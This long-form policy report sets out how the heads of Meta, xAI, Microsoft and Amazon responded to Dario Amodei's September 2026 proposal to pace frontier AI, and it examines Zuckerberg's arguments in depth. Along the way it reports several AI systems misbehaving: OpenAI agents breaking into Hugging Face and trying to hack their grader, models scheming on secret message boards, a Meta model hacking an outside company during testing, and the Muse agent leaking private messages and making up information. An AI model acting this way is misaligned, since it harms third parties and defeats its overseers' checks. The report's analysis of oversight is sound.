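# What the Leaders of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon Say About Pausing Frontier AI

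## What was proposed in September 2026, and what a pause means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, most of them American, compete to do that work. For years, campaigners and academics have asked them to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay asking the whole industry, including his own company, to improve its models more slowly.

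The leaders of four large American rivals responded differently to Amodei's proposal. Elon Musk of xAI agreed, Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused a coordinated slowdown, and Amazon asked for safeguards without a slowdown. How much each of them committed to depends on what Amodei proposed and on what they meant by a pause, since people use the word for several quite different things.

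### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to make models more capable at a slower rate. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training new models but take enough time with each one to align it (get it to behave as its makers intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expects progress to still feel fast.

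Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and each generation speeds up the next. He says this caused a drastic acceleration starting around the summer of 2026. The second is a security incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm, no worse in its motives but more capable, could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He concedes that milder incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

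Others inside the companies had publicly raised concerns before him. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta behind an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if needed. Amodei signed it. Then Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and said neither company was acting responsibly, as The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported on 10 September. Hours earlier, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research vice-president, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

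Amodei explains why he had not backed earlier calls of this kind. In 2023, he writes, nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive, cheat or attack anything. Studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks that even one or two extra years of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

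The plan has three steps, and each one widens the circle of people who have to agree.

A company can take the first step alone. It gives a team of outside safety testers, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, as a candidate. He puts this step first because the other two depend on it. Rivals can see a company's model releases but not its training runs, so a promise to train more slowly means little unless someone inside can confirm it. Anthropic committed to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

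Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, thinks that this comparison defeats the proposal, because bank supervisors are there by government requirement, backed by heavy fines. He expects that a tester who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares the testers to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron. This is a good objection to evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily, but it has less force against a legal requirement, which Amodei also wants. Karpf suspects, however, that any rules Amodei favours will resemble what Anthropic already does.

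In the second step, the frontier companies of democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The obstacle is competition law, because American courts are apt to treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as a cartel. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dispute that the companies need an exemption from those laws. They call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

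In the third step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as possible, and would have to find a way to verify that the other side complied. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), names China as the partner and adds that Washington should keep its export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced technology such as AI chips abroad. Seeking a deal with China while keeping those controls is difficult. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise considers international restraint harder than domestic regulation, though it notes that frontier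 AI's dependence on huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain provides real leverage.

Amodei does not insist that the steps come in order, and he put some numbers on the idea without waiting for the second. His follow-up essay, published on 30 November, outlines principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using new models to build their successors. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic adopted a version of that limit itself and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The law Amodei proposes would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first, very large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

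### Four things people call a pause

In the simplest kind of pause, a full halt, companies stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known request for one is the open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It would not apply to other AI research. None of the five leaders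 covered here (Zuckerberg, Musk, Nadella, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon) was among the prominent signatories that the organisers announced.

In a coordinated slowdown, Amodei's second step, several companies or countries keep developing their models but agree to improve them more slowly than they could. The terms matter a great deal to a company that is behind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AIs above a set level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Under a rule like that, a company well below the set level could develop its models at full speed until it got there, while the leaders waited. A limit on the rate of improvement would apply to leaders and followers alike, and would tend to keep them in their present order.

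In a unilateral delay, one company holds back its own model or product without any agreement, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's six-week postponement and OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 are examples. The company that delays bears the losses alone, which limits how long it will wait. Fortune made this point about the earlier training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, writing that each company wanted to show that it took safety seriously but did not want to slow down enough to lose customers to a more capable rival.

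The last kind is the conditional stop, which takes effect only when a model crosses a danger threshold. Amodei had proposed something of the sort in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: mandatory tests, with the government blocking the release of models that prove unsafe. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, works the idea out in more detail. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities; when a model fails, its developer pauses, and so do the others, until they have precautions in place. The paper describes four ways to hold them to it:

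1. The pause is voluntary, and only public pressure enforces it.
2. Developers agree among themselves in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to stop if any model fails.
4. The law requires both the tests and the pause.

Competition law is again the main obstacle. Under the third version, a trailing company might have to stop work because of a dangerous model that it could not yet build itself.

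A person can consistently support one of these and reject another, as Amodei does. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. In the same passage he said that the industry had to slow down, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he rejects a full halt, asks for a coordinated slowdown, practises unilateral delay and accepts a conditional stop. His reason is that democracies may lose their lead over China if only they halt, but could slow down without losing it if the slowdown is short compared with that lead. The conditional stop is the weak point, because Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met, and it has a commercial interest in continuing.

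Readers learn very little from a headline that a chief executive "backs a pause" unless they know what kind of pause and who else would have to stop.

### Who answered, and from what position

The quickest support came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to admit independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, also agreed that Saturday, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

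The second step would need legal backing from the US government and the third would need its diplomacy, but President Trump showed little interest in a slowdown. On 29 September he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The meeting produced a voluntary accord, signed by Trump and six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its subjects. Without a law, any slowdown would depend on what the companies were willing to do.

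That makes the companies just behind the leaders important. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have the money and computing power to compete with them, but are behind. A company's lag is how many months its best model is behind the best model available. The lag depends on the test used and changes with every release. The table lists who speaks for each of the four trailing companies.

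| Leader | Position | Where the company stands | Answer in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive, Meta | Trails with its own models | Refused a coordinated slowdown |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Trails with its Grok models | Agreed with Amodei |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Trails with its own models; large investor in OpenAI | Welcomed deliberate pacing |
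| Mustafa Suleyman | Leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence | As above | Microsoft's answer came from Nadella |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon | Trails with its own models; large investor in Anthropic | Amazon asked for safeguards without a slowdown |

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business under Jassy, also speaks for Amazon on these matters.

Karpf observed that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks that Amodei is sincere, and also that the plan benefits Anthropic. The effect on trailing companies depends on who slows down. If everybody slows down equally, a company that is six months behind stays behind, with less chance of overtaking anyone. Salib's point about China applies equally to Meta. But if only the leaders slow down, a pause is the best chance that a trailing company is likely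 to get, because it can continue at full speed and catch up or overtake them, which is known as filling the gap. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be more than enough to erase a six-month lag.

Microsoft and Amazon have mixed motives because each has invested in one of the companies that would slow down. Musk and Zuckerberg are in a simpler position, and they gave opposite answers. Would any of the five join a pause that bound their own company, or would they try to take the place of the companies that paused?

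## Zuckerberg on personal superintelligence and open weights

Zuckerberg had worked out most of his answer to Amodei before Amodei wrote his essay. In letters from July 2025 and August 2026, he argued that everybody should have very capable AI, and in the second he called this the way to make AI safe. Someone who believes this has little reason to want the work to slow down. The same belief shapes what Meta does with its models' weights, which affects a pause whether or not Meta joins it.

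### What Zuckerberg says is in sight

Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" to mean very capable AI given to each person to pursue their own goals. He introduced the idea on 30 July 2025 in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He begins by writing that over the previous few months Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now but undeniably, and concludes that "Developing superintelligence is now in sight." He gives no measurement of the improvement and does not return to it. Amodei cites AI that improves itself as one of his two reasons for slowing down, while Zuckerberg presents it as good news. Zuckerberg acknowledges danger only once, later in the letter, when he writes that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be rigorous about them.

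Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with unnamed "others in the industry" who, he says, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". This sounds like a hostile paraphrase of OpenAI's charter, which defines the company's goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Meta's alternative is an assistant with deep knowledge of its owner that runs on glasses, like those Meta sells, that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

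In 2025 Zuckerberg argued for spreading superintelligence on grounds of prosperity and freedom. He wrote that people pursuing their own aspirations have always driven progress, and that a free society should empower them as much as possible. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of 10 August 2026 about ten times as long as the 2025 text, he added a new claim, that spreading superintelligence would be safer than centralising it. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in the letter.

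### The balance-of-power argument

Stripped of its examples, Zuckerberg's reasoning goes like this:

1. People want different things and their interests conflict, so no single system can be aligned with everybody's values at once.
2. A single dominant superintelligence would therefore favour some people over others, however carefully its makers built it.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in markets and democratic government, provided that none is far stronger than the rest.
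4. If everyone has superintelligence, nobody is far stronger than the rest. If a few people, companies or governments have it, or if an AI answers to nobody, someone is.
5. So the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely, and the most dangerous is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

He supports the fourth step with thought experiments. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. One person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix security flaws.

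Each of Zuckerberg's examples compares a single owner with universal ownership. PPC Land pointed out that he skips the case in between, where access is broad but unequal, and his own plans make that case the likely one. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power. If one side in a lawsuit can buy a thousand times more computing power for its AI lawyer than the other side, it still has the better lawyer.

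Even so, wide distribution would do a good deal to prevent concentration of power. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares that goal but replied that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. He worries that every personal superintelligence might run on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licences. Shimabukuro (2026) reported his reply in an article written with AI assistance. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that Zuckerberg is right about open-source AI but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's.

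Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review each release against them. He also promises a private mode in which Meta cannot see the information a person's agent holds. But he concedes that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the votes can replace the directors.

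Zuckerberg's argument is weaker on misuse. He expects defenders to beat attackers because they will have more computing power, and because more people looking for flaws in open systems will find more of them. He cites Hugging Face, which relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities after its security incident, and this is fair evidence that wide access helps defenders. However, he says better security will be "definitively true" only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then an attacker needs only one unpatched system, and many hospitals and town councils patch slowly. He also writes that society must always give defenders "a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors, and expects defenders to have more advanced models in some cases. He therefore relies on the authorities having more than the public does, which is a mild form of the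 concentration he warns against.

The analogy with lawyers fails for biological weapons, because owning a model that can design a pathogen does not protect anyone from a neighbour who uses the same model to make one. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about this risk. He says that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, and he would rather control physical materials and speed up the approval of new medicines than restrict knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but PPC Land noted that he names no threshold or procedure for this. A company could follow that policy with a model on its own servers, which it can retrain or withdraw, but not with a model whose weights it has published, because it cannot change or recall the copies others have downloaded.

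Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, was most worried that Zuckerberg's letter treats safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone can control the AI. He does propose a form of control, in which many agents, aligned with different people, compete and check one another, and several leading labs build models with different values. For this to work, the agents have to go wrong in different ways, but agents that run on the same model share its flaws. Platformer pointed to OpenAI's models, which had been scheming against the company on secret message boards. Those agents cooperated instead of checking one another. Zuckerberg could reply that they all came from one company and that models from several companies would behave differently. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it.

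He also thinks that the market will solve alignment. Billions of people will not adopt agents they distrust, he argues, so if billions do adopt them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But widespread adoption would show only that people trust the agents, and that trust could be mistaken. A user who sees that an agent booked the right flight still cannot tell what it would do with more power and less supervision. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

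Zuckerberg described slow glimpses of recursive self-improvement in 2025, but his later account of it presents him with a dilemma. He writes that a lab that does not let its AI use a substantial share of its computing power to improve itself "will inherently fall behind". Yet a system that did this could in theory get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt and outweigh everyone else combined. His safeguard is for companies to devote the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he repeated this commitment in the September 2026 post in which he rejected a coordinated slowdown.

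By Zuckerberg's own figure, a majority share of the world's computing power is not enough by itself to protect people. A self-improving system with 1 per cent of that power, used 100 times as efficiently, would have slightly more effective intelligence than the other 99 per cent combined. With 10 per cent, it would have about eleven times as much as everyone else. A majority share protects people only if their agents get the efficiency gains almost as fast as the system makes them.

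### From Llama to Muse

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", although most of Meta's licences are too restrictive to meet software developers' definition of the term. If he wants to spread power, releasing open weights is the most direct way to do it, because Meta gives up control over the copies people download. His position on open weights has changed a lot in two years.

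Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023, as Fortune (2026) recounted, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept the weights of their best models private. Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in July 2024, in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay released with Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, because outsiders could inspect them and because governments and large institutions, with more computing power, could keep smaller bad actors in check. He added that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. Dataconomy quotes his forecast that future Llama models would become "the most advanced in the industry", starting the following year. It also quotes him saying on a 2024 podcast that if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and opening it seemed irresponsible,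 "then we won't".

The forecast was wrong, and by the summer of 2025 Meta was rebuilding its AI effort around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the July letter Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported this as a shift. The caution was not entirely new, since he had mentioned it in passing on the podcast, but the letter made it part of a statement of what Meta stood for.

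Meta's conduct then changed too. The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with its weights closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) contrasted it with the Llama family and noted that Zuckerberg had also promised new open models in the Muse series. In the August letter, he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". PPC Land noted that "some" and "soon" left him a lot of latitude. On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse, meaning that it was trained on the larger model's outputs. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with the model.

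On 12 October Meta released *Muse Wonder* (2026), its most capable series, through an online service that keeps the weights on Meta's own computers. Three days later it did publish the weights of an older, weaker model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave this model additional safety training, because anyone who downloads it can run it without Meta's filters, and reported that it met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the model is probably a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3 in September.

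Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) cites Bloomberg for this and contrasts it with a recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are compatible, because Meta is not keeping Muse Wonder for itself: developers can use it, though they cannot download it. But people then get their share of the balance of power through Meta's servers and on Meta's terms, which is Goertzel's complaint. The reason from 2024 no longer applies either, since Meta now offers its best models to developers as a service, much as its rivals do. In practice, Meta publishes a model's weights once it has a better model.

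### Why open weights undercut a pause

If the leading companies agreed to stop training stronger models for a year, each could still retrain, restrict or switch off the models on its own servers if somebody discovered a danger. A company that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies on computers all over the world. This matters most for the conditional stop. If a model fails its safety test after the weights are published, the developer can stop only its own work.

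Other people can also keep improving the model while the leading companies pause. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training Muse Spark Open further through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. Companies use these methods to turn a raw model into a capable agent, but someone could use them just as easily to remove the safety behaviour Meta added.

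Enforcement would be difficult. Amodei's plan depends on a small number of companies with enormous data centres, where evaluators can monitor the work on site. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers. Training it further takes more hardware, but far less than building such a model from scratch. The licence gives Meta some legal control. A company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to deploy the model, and every user has to accept a usage policy. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Even if Meta sued a user over the licence, it could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

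A company that is behind could benefit from publishing its model's weights during a pause, because thousands of outside developers would improve the model while the leading companies waited.

Meta's own releases would probably weaken a pause only a little at present. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight Chinese models released in the summer, so anyone who wanted a strong model to build on already had better ones. A developer who wanted to overtake the leaders by training an open model further would still need very large training runs, which are much easier to detect. Open weights mostly let followers close part of the gap without runs that large. Open releases would weaken a pause more if Meta or anyone else began publishing the weights of frontier models.

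Open models could also help a pause achieve its purpose, because academics can study how they misbehave without asking a company's permission. Meta similarly says that open releases help safety work advance across the field.

Zuckerberg supports American export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down, yet according to Kitson, Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers this a good outcome. Zuckerberg opens models anyway because he expects open models to make up a large share of the world's AI use and wants the best of them to be American. He also defends distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If the leading labs paused but kept selling access to their models, followers could use distillation to catch up.

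### Whether the framing leaves room to stop

Zuckerberg mostly argues against slowing AI releases. He writes that innovations spread within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He wants companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that officials can secure critical systems without delaying the public release. He thinks falling behind in AI overall would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than any specific issue in its development.

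Zuckerberg does allow that "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions" where American labs have extended their lead by more than a few months. That is close to Amodei's condition for a slowdown, so here they disagree more about the size of the lead than about the principle. On systems that improve themselves, Zuckerberg says that labs should watch them carefully and, at any sign of harmful behaviour, "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He does not say whether adjusting could mean halting, or who would decide. The directors' new power covers the release of models but not their training.

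That last limit fits badly with his own theory. He most fears a lab that trains a powerful model and keeps it, and a lab that delays its releases moves towards that if it continues to train, but not if it stops. If every lab slowed its training equally, everyone's share of the world's AI would stay the same, and so would the balance of power. Zuckerberg's objection to a coordinated slowdown therefore comes from his belief that somebody, most likely a Chinese lab, would keep going, not from the balance-of-power argument.

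To meet this objection, a slowdown would have to cover the Chinese labs. It would probably also have to limit the publication of weights, since followers could otherwise keep building on them. Zuckerberg wrote in August that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be "a mistake".

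## Zuckerberg's refusal of a coordinated slowdown

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published his proposal, Zuckerberg responded to it on X without naming him or Anthropic. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has a responsibility and an incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and "the ability to take its own actions" to make sure it does. The rest of the post mostly lists reasons to think the incentive is strong enough.

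His main reason is that labs that want users will work on alignment. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote. To those who want capabilities to wait until alignment catches up, he replied that trust and alignment are themselves becoming the capabilities that set one agent apart from another, and that a lab that neglects them will fall behind. If he is right, competition speeds up safety work along with everything else, and a slowdown would achieve very little.

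In his one sentence on liability, Zuckerberg wrote that a lab whose models do harm can expect "significant liability" and will work to avoid it. He did not say which laws he had in mind or how much a company might have to pay.

Zuckerberg thinks other companies could simply copy two practices. The first is independent evaluation, which he called industry best practice and which Meta's AI unit already uses "in several areas". This is much less demanding than Amodei's embedded evaluators. Zuckerberg did not name the areas or say whether Meta's evaluators may publish their findings. He said a larger and more diverse group of evaluators would help everyone.

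The other practice is to commit the "significant majority" of computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Even if a company keeps this promise, a small share of computing power could matter a great deal, judging by Zuckerberg's own August figures. It is also hard to tell what would break the promise, because training a better model both serves the people who use Meta's products and gives Meta's engineers a better tool for building the next model. Ten days after the post, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster, which would draw about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. According to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, he also thinks that enough computing power could reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by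 brute force. He has not explained whether a cluster like that counts towards the majority share.

### Pausing alone

Zuckerberg put his position more bluntly in an interview with Joanna Stern that NBC News published about 24 September. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination". He said a lab that sees problems should "take the time that you need internally" to proceed safely. Reuters took him to mean that a company could slow or even pause its own development over a safety concern.

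Zuckerberg does accept pauses, as long as each company decides on its own. Amodei accepts a similar conditional stop for Anthropic, but he also wants outsiders and eventually the law to take over part of the decision, whereas Zuckerberg thinks the company's own judgement is enough. Nvidia's Jensen Huang holds nearly the same position as Zuckerberg. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, on the day of Zuckerberg's post, Huang told an audience that a company should pause if it finds that a product is unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang named a finding that would be serious enough to stop for.

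Zuckerberg also told NBC that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and complained of rhetoric "filled with doom". He would rather developers focus on agents that understand what their users want and handle private information discreetly. This partly explains why he and Amodei disagree. Amodei worries about a swarm of agents taking over much of the internet, which would hurt everyone, including people who have never used an AI product. Zuckerberg talks mostly about agents that fail their own users, a problem companies have good commercial reasons to fix.

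### What Meta delayed

Zuckerberg cites Muse, a personal agent that shares its name with Meta's models, as evidence that a company can slow down alone. Meta launched it for adults in the United States on 8 September, a week before his post. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an agent that works by itself towards a goal the user sets. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, send emails, book travel and negotiate for the user. An agent like this needs access to a person's accounts, so a security flaw in it could do a lot of damage.

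Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held Muse back "for several months to focus on safety and security". He did not give the original launch date or describe a particular flaw, but he listed the protections Meta had built by launch. Each user's agent runs on its own secure virtual machine (a software-simulated computer isolated from the others). A separate module stores passwords so that the agent cannot read them directly. A second agent, called Sentinel, monitors the data going in and out, blocks anything that looks risky and asks the user for permission. In the interview of 25 September, he gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The agent may have information about its user's pregnancy or allergy, and it should get the table while disclosing as little as possible.

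In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal company posts, revealed that Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed to be meant for other people. Employees feared that it was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. In one case, an employee got a reminder on her personal phone to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, according to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026). Muse had also posted bank balances, according to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026). Meta called these isolated incidents.

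They may well have been. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by then, and Meta's employees are more likely than most people to notice a fault and know where to report it. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many more failures there would have been without the delay. But Meta delayed Muse to work on security and then released an agent that mishandled private messages, so the extra months did not fix the kind of problem they were meant to fix.

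Zuckerberg also used the delay to criticise Amodei: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." This is only partly fair, because Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, in the same essay that asked others to slow down. But Amodei would not slow down by much alone, because a slowdown loses most of its value if rivals carry on.

Meta's unilateral delay of Muse did not slow frontier development. Meta held back an application built on its models, and Zuckerberg does not claim that the company stopped training the models. Meta kept releasing stronger models from April to October. Delaying a release protects the public from a faulty product, but the lab can still build a more capable model in the meantime and use it internally.

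A delayed release can slow later training a little, because it postpones revenue and feedback from users. That would matter to a start-up with one product, but far less to Meta, which planned to spend $145 billion on computing capacity in 2026, about twice as much as the year before.

The Muse episode does support one of Zuckerberg's points, that a careful company can wait and still succeed. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that its success pushed OpenAI to unveil a rival agent, Dots, later that month. However, Muse was one of the first personal agents to become popular, so few rivals could take Meta's customers while it waited. A lab that holds back a frontier model for several months while two competitors are only weeks behind takes a much bigger risk.

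### Where market pressure works and where it fails

Zuckerberg's argument works only if a company loses money when its AI does harm, the loss is roughly as large as the harm, and the company sees the loss coming early enough to prevent it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the kind of harm.

Zuckerberg has a good case when the harm falls on a company's own customers. Meta plans to sell Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and few people will pay for an agent that reads out their bank balance. The employee who got the reminder about her sister knew at once from Muse's message that something was wrong. Meta has a strong reason to fix faults like that quickly.

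Even customers cannot punish a company for a fault they do not see. If Muse sends one person's conversation to a stranger, the stranger will notice, but the person whose conversation it was may never find out. The download figures also do not show whether users reject badly behaved agents, because people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times before the public read about the internal posts. The number of users who have left since then would be a better test.

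Customers have much less reason to punish harm to other people. The sister who wrote on Signal may not have been a Muse user, in which case she had no subscription to cancel. The problem is worse when the user intends the harm. Zuckerberg describes a misaligned agent as one that does not do what its user asks. By that standard, an agent that helps its owner defraud a pensioner is aligned, and the owner will be satisfied with it.

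Liability is supposed to cover harm to outsiders, such as the incident Meta disclosed on 5 August, six weeks before the post. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another organisation. It was the third such disclosure by an AI company in a few weeks, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta had hired Irregular, an independent security company, to test the model's hacking abilities. A misconfiguration in the test gave the model internet access, and it exploited a security vulnerability in an outside company's service. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) adds that Meta was investigating and promised to publish a report.

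Customer demand could not have prevented this, because customers could not reject a model that was still in testing. Delaying the release could not have prevented it either, and might have left more time for tests of this kind. The outside company could perhaps have sued, but it would have had to work out whether to blame Meta, which built the model, or Irregular, which set up the test. A modest claim for damages also does little to deter a company of Meta's size.

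The incident also shows why labs can't always rely on their own precautions. Irregular said that Anthropic had disclosed the fault in the test environment the week before. The two rivals had the same problem because they used the same contractor, and either could have learned about it sooner from the other than from its own records. Sharing information about incidents is a much smaller step than slowing down together, but it is still coordination, and companies that worry about lawsuits have a reason to keep quiet, which greater liability could strengthen.

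Zuckerberg could correctly point out that a misconfigured test does not prove that anyone is moving too fast, that better containment would have prevented the break-in, and that Meta disclosed it without an industry agreement. But the misconfiguration did damage only because the model was good enough at hacking to exploit it. The same mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve, so labs need time to make their testing safer before they have more dangerous models to test.

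A company may also discover a harm, or admit to it, long after people have started using the product. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of American states that it had designed its social media platforms to be addictive and misled consumers about the harm they could do to children and teenagers. It also agreed to a daily usage limit for teenagers and stronger age checks.

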